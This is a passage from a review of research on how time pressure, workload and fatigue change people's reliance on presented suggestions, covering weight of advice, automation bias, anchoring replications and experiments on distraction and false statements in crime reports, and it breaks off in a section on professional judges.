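# How time pressure, workload and fatigue affect reliance on presented suggestions

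## What is being tested and how reliance is measured

In research on judgment, reliance is the extent to which an answer people have already seen affects the answer they then give. For example, an official in a benefits office opens a claim for disability benefit. The file holds forty pages of medical letters and a draft decision refusing the claim, and two hundred more files are waiting. She can read the letters to check whether the refusal is justified, or she can sign it and move on. She is a high-volume adjudicator, meaning an official or judge who decides large numbers of individual cases under output targets or a backlog. The draft decision is a suggestion, which here means any answer, number, recommendation or draft that a person sees before giving a final judgment, whether it comes from a colleague, a computer or a chatbot.

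The usual hypothesis is that people check suggestions less when a deadline, a second task or a long day leaves them with less time and attention. The suggestion then has more influence on what they decide, and if it is wrong, the mistake is more likely to end up in work under their name.

People can rely more on suggestions without making worse decisions, and they can catch fewer errors even when their reliance hasn't increased. A researcher who measures only reliance, decision quality or error detection can easily mistake it for one of the others.

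### The terms

Anchoring is the pull of a final judgment toward a value seen beforehand, even one that carries no information. The official has anchored if she guesses a larger overpayment after noticing a reference number ending in 900 than she would have after one ending in 100. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it.

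Automation bias means giving a computer's output too much weight, so that its errors become the user's errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, where people act on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, participants acted on clinically incorrect alerts and overlooked errors that had triggered no alert. An experiment that presents an explicit answer for every case can only produce commission errors, so it does not test one of the worries about a busy office, that people will miss problems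 the system did not flag.

People are under time pressure when they have less time than they would choose to take. Experimenters create it with a countdown, a brief display or a limit on total time, and employers create it with quotas. At passport control, reported targets range from 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Time pressure can reduce accuracy even when nobody offers a suggestion. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an earlier experiment in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy after a 0.2-second look and nearly 90% after a two-second look.

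Cognitive load is the demand on attention and working memory from the task itself or from a second task done at the same time. For example, the official's load increases when she answers the phone while reading the medical letters. Fatigue comes from work already done, so she may feel it at four o'clock even if the phone isn't ringing.

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check whether a suggestion is right, and it rises with the depth of the check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models early checks as easy ones that catch obvious errors, and deeper checks as harder work, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. An official can compare a date of birth with a passport in seconds. Finding out whether a claimant can walk fifty metres may mean phoning a doctor, who may not ring back.

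### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure movement. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. Then they compute

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Suppose the official first estimates an overpayment at £400, sees a suggestion of £1,000 and settles on £580. She has moved £180 of a possible £600, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 that she adopted it in full.

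*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description implied low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it implied good quality. Most of these shifts are too small. The average of two independent, equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either, so the sensible weight on advice is 0.5, which means moving halfway, and higher when the adviser is the better judge. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 people who judged the direction of moving dots alongside artificial advisers. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, yet participants gave their advice a weight of only 0.36. Participants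 did give more weight to the more accurate advisers, but they adjusted much less than was optimal under a Bayesian model.

This already complicates the hypothesis about pressure. For two independent, unbiased estimates, the best weight on the advice is the person's own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If haste doubles the official's variance and leaves the adviser's alone, the best weight climbs from one half to two thirds. Seeing her move further toward the advice under a deadline is not, then, evidence that anything has gone wrong. (An arbitrary anchor is different. It contains nothing worth moving toward, so any movement is a mistake.)

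The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and many researchers clip such values to that range. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that a mean of 0.3 may look as if everyone blended the two numbers when people actually used a mixture of strategies. For example, the mean would also be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice completely and the other seven ignored it.

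### Movement, wrong adoptions and missed errors

Officials mostly make yes-or-no decisions, so researchers measure their reliance by counting cases. The counts cover three things that readers often confuse: how far people move toward suggestions, how often they adopt wrong ones, and how many of the wrong ones they detect.

Movement in a yes-or-no task is the share of answers that people change to match the suggestion. The clearest measure of wrong adoptions is the number of negative consultations, cases in which someone changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Error detection is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects. These three measures need not rise or fall together. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that pathologists under time pressure moved further toward an AI's figures without making more negative consultations.

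*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of human reliance on AI and found the field's measures fragmented. Eight of the studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right. The review also lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. In one of these, a person whose first answer is wrong sees the same wrong answer from the AI and sticks with it. A traditional scoring scheme counts this as over-reliance, even though the person would have made the mistake anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice match.

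### A worked example

Suppose an aid supplies suggestions that are right 92% of the time. A reviewer answers each of 1,000 yes-or-no cases herself, then sees the aid's answer and adopts it half the time when they disagree. Without pressure, she is right 80% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the aid's.

The aid gets 80 cases wrong, and she gets 64 of those right. Among the 920 cases that the aid gets right, she gets 184 wrong. They therefore disagree in 248 cases. She switches to the aid's answer in 124 of them, which corrects 92 of her mistakes and replaces 32 of her correct answers with wrong ones. She keeps her correct answer in the other 32 cases where only the aid was wrong, so she detects 32 of its 80 errors, or 40%. She had no chance of catching the remaining 16 because she had made the same mistake.

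Now let pressure cut her unaided accuracy to 65% and change nothing else.

| | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right on her own | 80% | 65% |
| Reviewer and aid disagree | 24.8% | 37.4% |
| Reviewer changes her answer | 12.4% | 18.7% |
| Wrong first answer repaired | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Correct first answer overturned | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Final answer matches the aid's | 87.6% | 81.3% |
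| Share of the aid's errors detected | 40% | 32.5% |
| Final answer right | 86.0% | 78.5% |

The reviewer followed the aid in half of all disagreements both with and without pressure, so her willingness to defer did not change. The measures shifted only because her initial answers were wrong more often under pressure. A researcher who counted changed answers would conclude that reliance had risen by half, while one who counted final agreement with the aid would conclude that it had dropped. Negative consultations fell, which looks like an improvement, but error detection fell too.

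Assuming that her errors are independent of the aid's is generous, because she may well misjudge the same files. In that case, she will disagree with the aid less often when it is wrong than this assumption implies.

### When relying more is sensible

In the example, the aid is right in 74% of disagreements without pressure and in 86% under it. A reviewer who cannot tell in which disagreements the aid is right would do best to follow it every time. She would then be right in 92% of cases but would detect none of the aid's errors. Following it more often, though not always, would also help. If pressure led her to adopt the aid's answer in three quarters of disagreements instead of half, her final accuracy under pressure would rise from 78.5% to about 85%, while her error detection would fall from 32.5% to about 16%. Someone who measured only error detection would wrongly conclude that her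 decisions had become worse.

Pressure can even reverse whose answer she should choose when she and the aid disagree. With a weaker aid that is right 75% of the time, she should keep her own answer when she is unhurried and 80% accurate, but take the aid's when she is hurried and 65% accurate. If the aid is less accurate than she is even when she hurries, deferring to it more lowers her accuracy, unless she can pick out the cases where it is right.

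All this treats her unaided accuracy as fixed, whereas a real official can improve accuracy by taking more time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this tradeoff. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while a missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. If 8% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time under his formula is about 11 minutes, after which errors survive in 0.85% of drafts. Suppose a full queue makes each of the reviewer's minutes worth twice as much. The later loss is then equivalent to only 300 of those minutes, and the threshold doubles to 1.7%. The best checking time falls to just under 8 minutes, so twice as many errors get through even though the reviewer has not misjudged anything.

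People do seem to weigh effort against reward in roughly this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that participants over-relied less on an AI when they could earn a bonus for getting the task right, and more when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. They concluded that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

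Checking less can still be a bad choice. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the aid errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes per task on the clock but lose more than 33 once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Like the sensible reviewer with the full queue, she checks less and misses more. Lijo suggests that an experimenter could tell the two apart by varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate. The time saved and the harm can also fall on different people, as when an official saves time by signing a wrong refusal and the claimant bears most of the harm.

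### What would show harm

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two differ. By that definition, the reviewer's reliance is 50% in both columns of the table, as it should be. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would. The paper distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. In a reanalysis of an experiment on law-school admission questions, participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from failing to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

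*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to make a similar distinction between how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs and how much evidence the person demands before accepting an output. Pressure might affect either. If a reviewer only starts demanding less evidence, her decisions may get better or worse, depending on how good the aid is. Losing the ability to tell good suggestions from bad makes her decisions worse with any aid, unless she was already ignoring the difference or always following either the aid or her own judgment.

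People start with some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in *Beyond AI advice*. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted its answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. The typical participant therefore rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice, so encouraging more deference could have helped.

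To show that pressure makes reliance harmful, a researcher needs to know how often people adopt correct suggestions, how often they adopt wrong ones, and how well they would have done alone under the same pressure. Recording what people checked also helps, because the hypothesis is about checking and a final answer does not reveal it. Asking people for their own answer before they see the suggestion gives the cleanest data, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But the official with the draft never writes down a first answer, and writing one down may change what people do. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes evidence that people anchor on their own initial estimates and so move too little toward advice.

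The alternative is to randomly assign people to see no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one, with and without a deadline. In the worked example, a wrong suggestion would lower accuracy from 80% to 40% without a deadline and from 65% to 32.5% with one. The loss is smaller under the deadline, at 32.5 points rather than 40, even though people catch fewer errors. If the deadline instead raised adoption to three quarters, accuracy after a wrong suggestion would fall to about 16%, a loss of about 49 points. Correct suggestions would also help more, so the net effect of higher adoption would depend on how often the aid is wrong in ordinary use and how much harm its errors do. An experiment that makes half of the suggestions wrong, to get enough errors to study, makes deference look more harmful than it would be with an aid that is wrong less often.

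## Arbitrary numbers under a deadline or a memory load

Arbitrary anchors, such as a number from a wheel of fortune, allow a simpler test of the hypothesis than an aid that is usually right, because any movement toward them is a mistake. Early experiments suggested that hurried or distracted people are easier to anchor, but the effect has mostly not appeared in larger, stricter experiments.

### Settling on an early answer

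In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training to be teachers. They studied three seemingly unrelated habits: judging a person by whatever one hears first, ethnic stereotyping, and numerical anchoring. They proposed that in each case people reach a judgment and then "freeze", becoming less aware of alternatives and of evidence that doesn't fit. They expected a deadline to make people freeze sooner, and the fear of having their judgment evaluated and found wrong to keep them considering alternatives. Time pressure strengthened all three effects, and fear of error weakened them.

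Kruglanski and Freund also expected a deadline to matter more to people who feared evaluation. This makes sense if people with nothing to fear settle on an answer early anyway, because a deadline then cuts little thinking short. If the same holds in an office, a tight quota harms a conscientious official's work more than a careless one's.

Later experiments supported the part about fear. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* describes three more experiments on first impressions, all of which came out as predicted. One varied both the time pressure and how serious a mistake would be for the person being judged. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, found that students who had just sat a long final exam relied more on first impressions than fresher students did, and that the difference disappeared when the students had to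 account for their judgments. The students played a personnel manager and could choose which documents to read before assessing a job applicant, which gave a useful measure of how much they checked. According to *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), the tired students asked for fewer pages and the accountable ones asked for more.

None of these follow-ups involved a number, though, and the anchor in the 1983 task was part of the problem itself, unlike an arbitrary number from a wheel of fortune. Participants estimated the probability of compound events, where people tend to stay too close to the probability of a single event. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, but someone in a hurry may say something nearer 90%. A person with enough time can calculate the right answer from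 the 90% figure.

### Numbers people supply for themselves

In most anchoring experiments the experimenter supplies the number, but people also come up with their own. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and adjust downward because she knows vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Someone who has just compared the length of a river with a random number may not know whether that number is too high or too low, so thinking longer won't necessarily move his estimate away from it.

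In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had participants describe their reasoning aloud. Participants mentioned adjusting only when they had come up with the anchor themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) concluded that the adjustment falls short because people stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to keep searching. If our vodka drinker would believe anything from −10°C to −30°C, she starts at 0°C and stops at around −10°C, although the middle of her range is −20°C.

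Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, so a second task should make people stop earlier. In one of the 2006 experiments, people under a heavy cognitive load did stay closer to their own anchors than people under a light one. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), a theory paper that reviews this work, says time pressure and alcohol also reduce adjustment. But when the number was supplied, an early experiment by Mussweiler and Strack found that time pressure didn't change its effect on people's estimates. Paying people to be accurate usually didn't help either. Many psychologists concluded that supplied numbers work mainly by bringing to mind facts that fit them. That takes little effort, so a deadline shouldn't disrupt it much.

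Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, disputed this split. They found that people who want to be accurate also adjust further from supplied numbers if they know which direction to go. Uncertainty about direction had hidden this adjustment in earlier studies. Their finding makes the hypothesis more relevant to offices, where the suggestion nearly always comes from someone else. An official who can see that a draft overpayment figure is too high knows to adjust it downward, and by this account she would adjust it further if she had the time and energy.

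The memory-load result has not held up. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated the key experiments in three studies with 657 people. Anchoring appeared reliably, but cognitive load did not change its strength, whether people generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter supplied it. Warning people about anchoring made no difference either, nor did how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page that tracks replications of the 2006 paper, lists this replication as mixed and another, of the experiment on warnings, as failed.

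### Sums against the clock

Most anchoring questions are about something people half remember, such as the height of a mountain. Smith and Windschitl (2011), in *Biased calculations*, used sums instead, so that participants could see everything they needed. A question might be whether 728 + 136 + 545 is more or less than 824, a number the experimenters described as random. The sum disappeared from the screen after either 4 or 15 seconds, and the student then typed an answer or a best guess. The comparison numbers were either well below the true answers, at 700 to 900, or well above them, at 2,100 to 2,300.

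The experimenters dropped three students who weren't trying, and the remaining 72 each did sums under both time limits. Few finished the arithmetic. With 15 seconds, 11.1% of answers were exactly right, and with 4 seconds, 0.2% were. Answers leaned toward the random number under both limits, and more so under the shorter one. The difference in the random number's effect between the two limits (the interaction) was suggestive but missed the usual .05 threshold (p = .07).

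Such a pattern could arise simply because more students complete the sum in 15 seconds than in 4. Students who complete it are not affected by the anchor, so the average pull falls even if everyone who guesses is equally biased. Smith and Windschitl checked this by removing every answer within 5 of the correct one. The interaction weakened to p = .13, which neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

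Their second study dealt with this better. The sums were harder, with totals between 4,000 and 8,000, and the limits were 5 and 15 seconds. The random numbers were below 1,000 or above 11,000, too extreme for anyone to sensibly take as hints. Hardly anyone could finish, with no exactly right answers under the short limit and 2.1% under the long one. The interaction was now p = .02, and it stayed at .02 when the nearly correct answers were excluded. So extra time seems to have protected even people who never completed the sum. A student who has added the thousands already knows that the total can't be anywhere near a random number like 783, which limits how far their estimate can move toward it.

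That second study had only 32 students, and a p-value of .02 from so small a sample is weak support for an interaction. It is still the most direct evidence that a deadline can increase the influence of a meaningless number. Smith and Windschitl thought that the anchor made similar numbers, or just the idea of "large" or "small", come to mind more easily, which matters more when people are guessing than when they are calculating. They did not think that students started from the anchor and adjusted, since it is hard to see why anyone would do that while adding three numbers.

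### The time hypothesis

The claim that people with more time are less anchored is known as the time hypothesis of anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote it down as a formula. They picture a person who tests whether the current value seems plausible, moves a step away from the anchor if it doesn't, and tests again:

adjustment after time t = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, as long as t is less than number × pause

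adjustment after that = number × strength.

Here "pause" is the time between steps, "strength" is the size of a step, "number" is how many steps the person will take before stopping, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole step. For example, suppose a person's anchor for a river's length is 1,000 km too high, and she moves 100 km every two seconds until she is satisfied after five steps. After four seconds she has moved 200 km, so her estimate is still 800 km too high. After ten seconds she has moved 500 km, and she won't move further even if she has more time.

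A deadline therefore matters only if it arrives before the person would have stopped anyway. The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows in advance whether the steps take milliseconds or minutes. People in a hurry might also take the steps faster instead of stopping sooner, and then a deadline would change nothing.

Earlier tests had given mixed results. Yik and colleagues (2019) had people infer the feelings of story characters, using verbal anchors instead of numbers. A limit on total time strengthened anchoring, but only when the anchor was high. Zong and Guo (2022) had consumers judge prices and found no difference. In an older experiment, numbers flashed too briefly to notice influenced price estimates only under time pressure, but a later attempt to reproduce this found no influence at all. None of these tests was preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed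 to a design and analysis beforehand.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) provide the cleanest support in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. They charged people for their time instead of imposing a deadline. Participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable and ten earlier departures. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points (about a third of a cent) for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

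That was enough to change what they did. The researchers inferred each person's anchor from the pattern of predictions and calculated how much of the distance to the correct value the person covered:

| | No charge for error | Charge for error |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

When only time was expensive, people moved less than half as far from the starting number toward the correct answer as they did with no charges. When error was expensive too, they moved about as far as without charges. Kruglanski and Freund had described the same offsetting effect, with embarrassment rather than money as the penalty for error. Lieder and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sensible trade of accuracy for speed, much like the one made by the reviewer with the full queue.

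After exclusions the experiment had only 24 participants, and the researchers had to infer which anchors they used. A second experiment supplied the anchors and found the same pattern. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differs so much from a normal anchoring experiment that the effect may not be anchoring. The experiments also don't show what happens when someone else sets the pace. A person who pays for each second can choose which predictions to spend longer on, but a quota may force her to stop before she finishes a prediction that needs more time.

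### Four preregistered tests

Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. They varied the task and the time limit, partly so that one wrong guess about how fast people adjust would not invalidate all four studies.

| Study | People | Task | Time limit | Pull toward the anchor? | Stronger under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Lengths of rivers | 120 seconds in total, or none | Yes, large | No |
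| 2 | 290 | Distances between cities | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, estimates moved away | No |
| 3 | 60 | Number of letters in a grid | 1 second to answer, or none | No | No |
| 4 | 368 | General knowledge | 7 seconds each, or none | Yes, large | No |

In Study 1, participants estimated the lengths of 30 rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor, a figure about half or twice the real length. The analysis used only the first six rivers. High anchors produced estimates 1,629 km longer than low anchors did among hurried participants and 1,507 km longer among the others. The difference between the groups was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.38. The study was large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest effect.

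The limit also may not have hurried participants much. The hurried group scored far higher than the unhurried group on "I felt time pressure" but no higher on "I hurried up", which the researchers had chosen in advance as their check. The completion figures may explain the difference. Nearly all the unhurried participants finished the 30 rivers, in a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds a river. Most of the hurried ones got through only 12 to 17 rivers in a median of 124 seconds, or 7 to 10 seconds a river. They apparently felt the pressure but kept to much the same pace and ran out of time.

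Study 2 controlled the time for each answer. Participants saw the names of two European cities and a hint about the distance between them, which served as the anchor. They then clicked on a scale from 0 to 1,300 km during the last two seconds of the allotted time. People given 4 seconds and people given 22 seconds adjusted by similar amounts. But raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the average estimate by about 56 km, the opposite of the usual anchoring effect. The researchers suspect that the scale, which had the anchor marked on it, caused this reversal. Because estimates did not move toward the anchor, the study could not test whether a deadline strengthens that effect.

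In Study 3, participants saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15". They then chose between the correct count of the letter b and a wrong count that was closer to the hint. Hints did not make people choose the wrong count more often, with or without a one-second limit. The results slightly favored the time hypothesis, and the study had only 60 of its planned 100 participants, so it is weak evidence either way.

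Study 4 is the best of the set. Participants saw another person's supposed answer for five seconds and then estimated the height of the tallest redwood, the number of countries in the United Nations or the top speed of a house cat. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for those without, so this time the limit clearly worked. Anchors had a large effect and explained about a quarter of the variance in estimates that other factors left unexplained. Their interaction with time pressure explained less than 1%. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who missed the limit, and these may have been the people under the most pressure.

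Pooling all four studies gives a correlation of .02 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring, with a 95% interval from −.045 to .086. Even the top of that interval would be a small effect. But the pooled result is weaker evidence than it appears, because 350 of the 898 participants were in the two studies where anchors did not attract estimates. The evidence against the time hypothesis comes mainly from Study 4 and, to a lesser extent, Study 1.

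Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not move steadily away from an anchor over time, and they don't expect larger studies to show otherwise. They suggest that people may instead go back and forth, moving away from the anchor and then partly returning. If so, extra time would allow more adjustments without necessarily leaving people further from the anchor.

### What extra time can add

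This verdict seems right for general-knowledge questions. Someone who doesn't know how fast a cat can run won't learn it by thinking for another five seconds. She may also be reluctant to move far from the number she has just seen, however long she thinks. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one experiment, participants who first considered whether the answer lay within a small distance of the anchor adjusted less than those who considered a larger distance.

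Sums are different, because another ten seconds of adding gives the student new information. The same is true of the compound probabilities in the 1983 experiments and, to some extent, of the bus predictions, where participants could reason from examples of past departures. These are the tasks in which pressure increased anchoring. They also come from the older or smaller studies, so the pattern could be due to chance in which experiments came out positive.

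Still, the preregistered studies do not test it. The letter-grid study comes closest, since anyone can count letters. But the grid disappeared after two seconds in every condition, so people with unlimited time to answer had no more time to count than the rest. In the other three studies, people either knew the answer or had to guess.

The hypothesis that remains is narrower than Kruglanski and Freund's original. A deadline probably does little to change how much a number influences people who have only a hunch to set against it. It may increase the number's influence when they could have worked out the answer, because it stops them from doing the work. Röseler and colleagues had to exclude anyone from Study 1 who admitted to looking up the length of a river, but for an official with a forty-page file, looking things up is most of the job. If her quota leaves no time to open the medical letters,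 she has to guess, much like someone asked how fast a cat can run.

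## False statements in a crime report, read while distracted

Suppose a summary of an official's forty-page file says that the claimant has a part-time job, but a colleague has written in the margin that the job belongs to someone else with the same name. The official should decide as if she had never read about the job. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether people can do this when they are distracted or in a hurry, and concluded that both conditions lead people to believe false statements and act on them.

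### Believing first and rejecting later

The experiments draw on a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers, René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it, whereas Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves believing it. The 1993 paper, quoted in Le Moyne College's *Do You Believe Everything You Read or Watch on Media?*, summarizes Spinoza's view as "the act of understanding is the act of believing". On this view, people can still reject a statement they have understood, but that takes a further step, which a distracted or hurried person may never reach.

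Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the mind to a library. A librarian can separate fiction from nonfiction by tagging every book, or by tagging only the fiction and letting readers assume that untagged books are fact. The second system takes less work, but if someone interrupts the librarian before she tags a novel, readers may take it for fact. If the mind tags only false statements, distraction should make people remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. If it tags both kinds, distraction should damage memory for both.

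In the 1990 study, participants saw invented translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and learned whether each one was true or false. According to Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, interrupting participants hardly affected how often they later identified true statements correctly (55% without interruption and 58% with it), but reduced correct identification of false statements from 55% to 35%.

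### The prison sentences

The 1993 experiments used crime reports instead of vocabulary, so a false belief could influence a decision. In the first one, 35 participants acted as trial judges and read two reports aloud as the text moved across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other more excusable. A stream of digits moved along below the text, and half the participants had to press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal. Read the Sequences gives the averages:

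| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 |
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 |

Distraction made the effect of the false statements about five times as large. Nearly all of the increase came from the report with damaging falsehoods, where distraction added about four years to the sentence. In the report with false excuses, it took off only 0.2 years. If distracted readers simply fail to reject what they read, the excuses should also have worked better on them, though the excuses may just have been weak.

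In the memory test, distracted participants remembered more of the false statements as true than the others did, and they did no worse on the true statements. This also seemed to support Spinoza. But Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, point out that the digit search distracted participants only while they read the false statements. Either philosopher could therefore have predicted that they would remember the true ones as well as the others did.

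The second experiment again used a criminal defendant and a distracting task. Distracted participants again remembered more false statements as true, but they also completely forgot more statements, both true and false. This looks more like generally poor memory than a failure of one particular step.

Only the third experiment tested time pressure, which it used in place of the second task. Participants read about a college student instead of a criminal and rated how likable the student was. Those who were hurried believed the false information about the student and used it in their ratings.

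### Statements that are easy to reject

Several later studies found that the effect depends on the statement. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) noticed that some statements are informative when false. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "Amy is liberal". Someone who learns that this is false can remember that Amy is conservative, and doesn't need to store the original sentence tagged as false. But learning that a man does not walk barefoot to work gives someone little to remember instead. Hasson and colleagues found the 1990 pattern only for the second kind of statement.

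Background knowledge also helps people quickly recognize statements such as "soft soap is edible" as false, even when they are distracted. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook more false statements for true than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but the pattern reversed when the claims were implausible.

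A second objection is that the memory tests may have measured guessing. Someone who remembers a statement but has forgotten its label will probably guess that it was true, because most of what people hear is true. Distraction makes people forget more labels, so they guess more often and call more false statements true, even if they never believed them. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory for the labels from guessing. When students learned trivia, distraction weakened their memory for both "true" and "false" labels. When they learned Hopi translations like those in the 1990 study, it weakened only their memory for "true" labels, the opposite of what the accept-first account predicts.

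Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that people who had to answer "true" or "false" tended to answer "true", but this tendency disappeared when they could say they were undecided instead of guessing. Street later found a similar pattern in distracted participants, who gave more "true" answers only when "unsure" was not an option.

The accept-first account still has defenders. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people tend to believe a statement even if they know beforehand that it is false. A more recent philosophy paper, *Belief*, adds that people reason from what they accepted while distracted, which goes beyond guessing on a memory test. The prison terms support this, since nobody had to guess a label to choose one. However, a reader who couldn't remember whether the defendant really had a criminal record might reasonably have given that possibility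 some weight. The prison terms therefore show that false information influenced decisions, but not that anyone believed it on first reading.

### The same bias without distraction

Whether distraction makes the problem worse matters more to an office than the philosophers' dispute. Pantazi and colleagues repeated the crime-report task in French and found that distraction did not make the problem worse. They analyzed data from 74 participants, having calculated from the 1993 results that 12 would be enough to detect an effect of the original size.

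Participants heard two recorded reports, in which a man read the true statements and a woman the false ones, or the other way round. Half the participants also counted every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). They all then judged each criminal on several scales, including a prison term and how dangerous he seemed. Undistracted participants judged the criminal with the damaging false statements more harshly by 0.57 standard deviations, and distracted participants did so by 0.48. Counting verbs worsened memory for every kind of statement, so it did take up attention, but it did not increase the influence of the false ones.

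Their second experiment closely copied the original, with moving text and a search for the digit 5. False statements again influenced both groups, by 1.35 standard deviations in the distracted group and 1.00 in the other, and the difference between the groups was not significant. This experiment provides weaker evidence than the first. After the researchers excluded 20 of 63 participants, the remaining 43 were too few to rule out a moderate difference. The distracted participants also responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so many may have largely given up on the digit search.

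The 1993 result may therefore have been due to chance in a small sample, or it may depend on details of the task. Pantazi and colleagues also suggest that students today may be better at multitasking. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure.

Participants who had nothing else to do consistently showed a bias. It remained in a third experiment with 43 undistracted participants. Half the statements in that experiment were true and half were false, so participants could not have been relying on a sensible assumption that most of the report was accurate.

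The bias mostly disappeared in a fourth experiment, also with 43 people. They read a short summary of each crime, followed by separate statements with "true" or "false" printed underneath. They were no more likely to remember false statements as true than true ones as false. People may find it easier to remember the label on a separate sentence than on part of a story, or a false statement may seem more believable when it fits the story around it. But the experiments didn't randomly assign people to a story or a list, and the two formats differed in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the format mattered.

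### Professional judges

Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, played the recorded crime reports to 71 students acting as mock jurors and then to 42 professional judges, who, unlike the students, had practice in ignoring evidence through their work. The judges came from the law courts of a European capital and had nearly ten years' experience on average. No participant had a second task, and each recording lasted less than two minutes.

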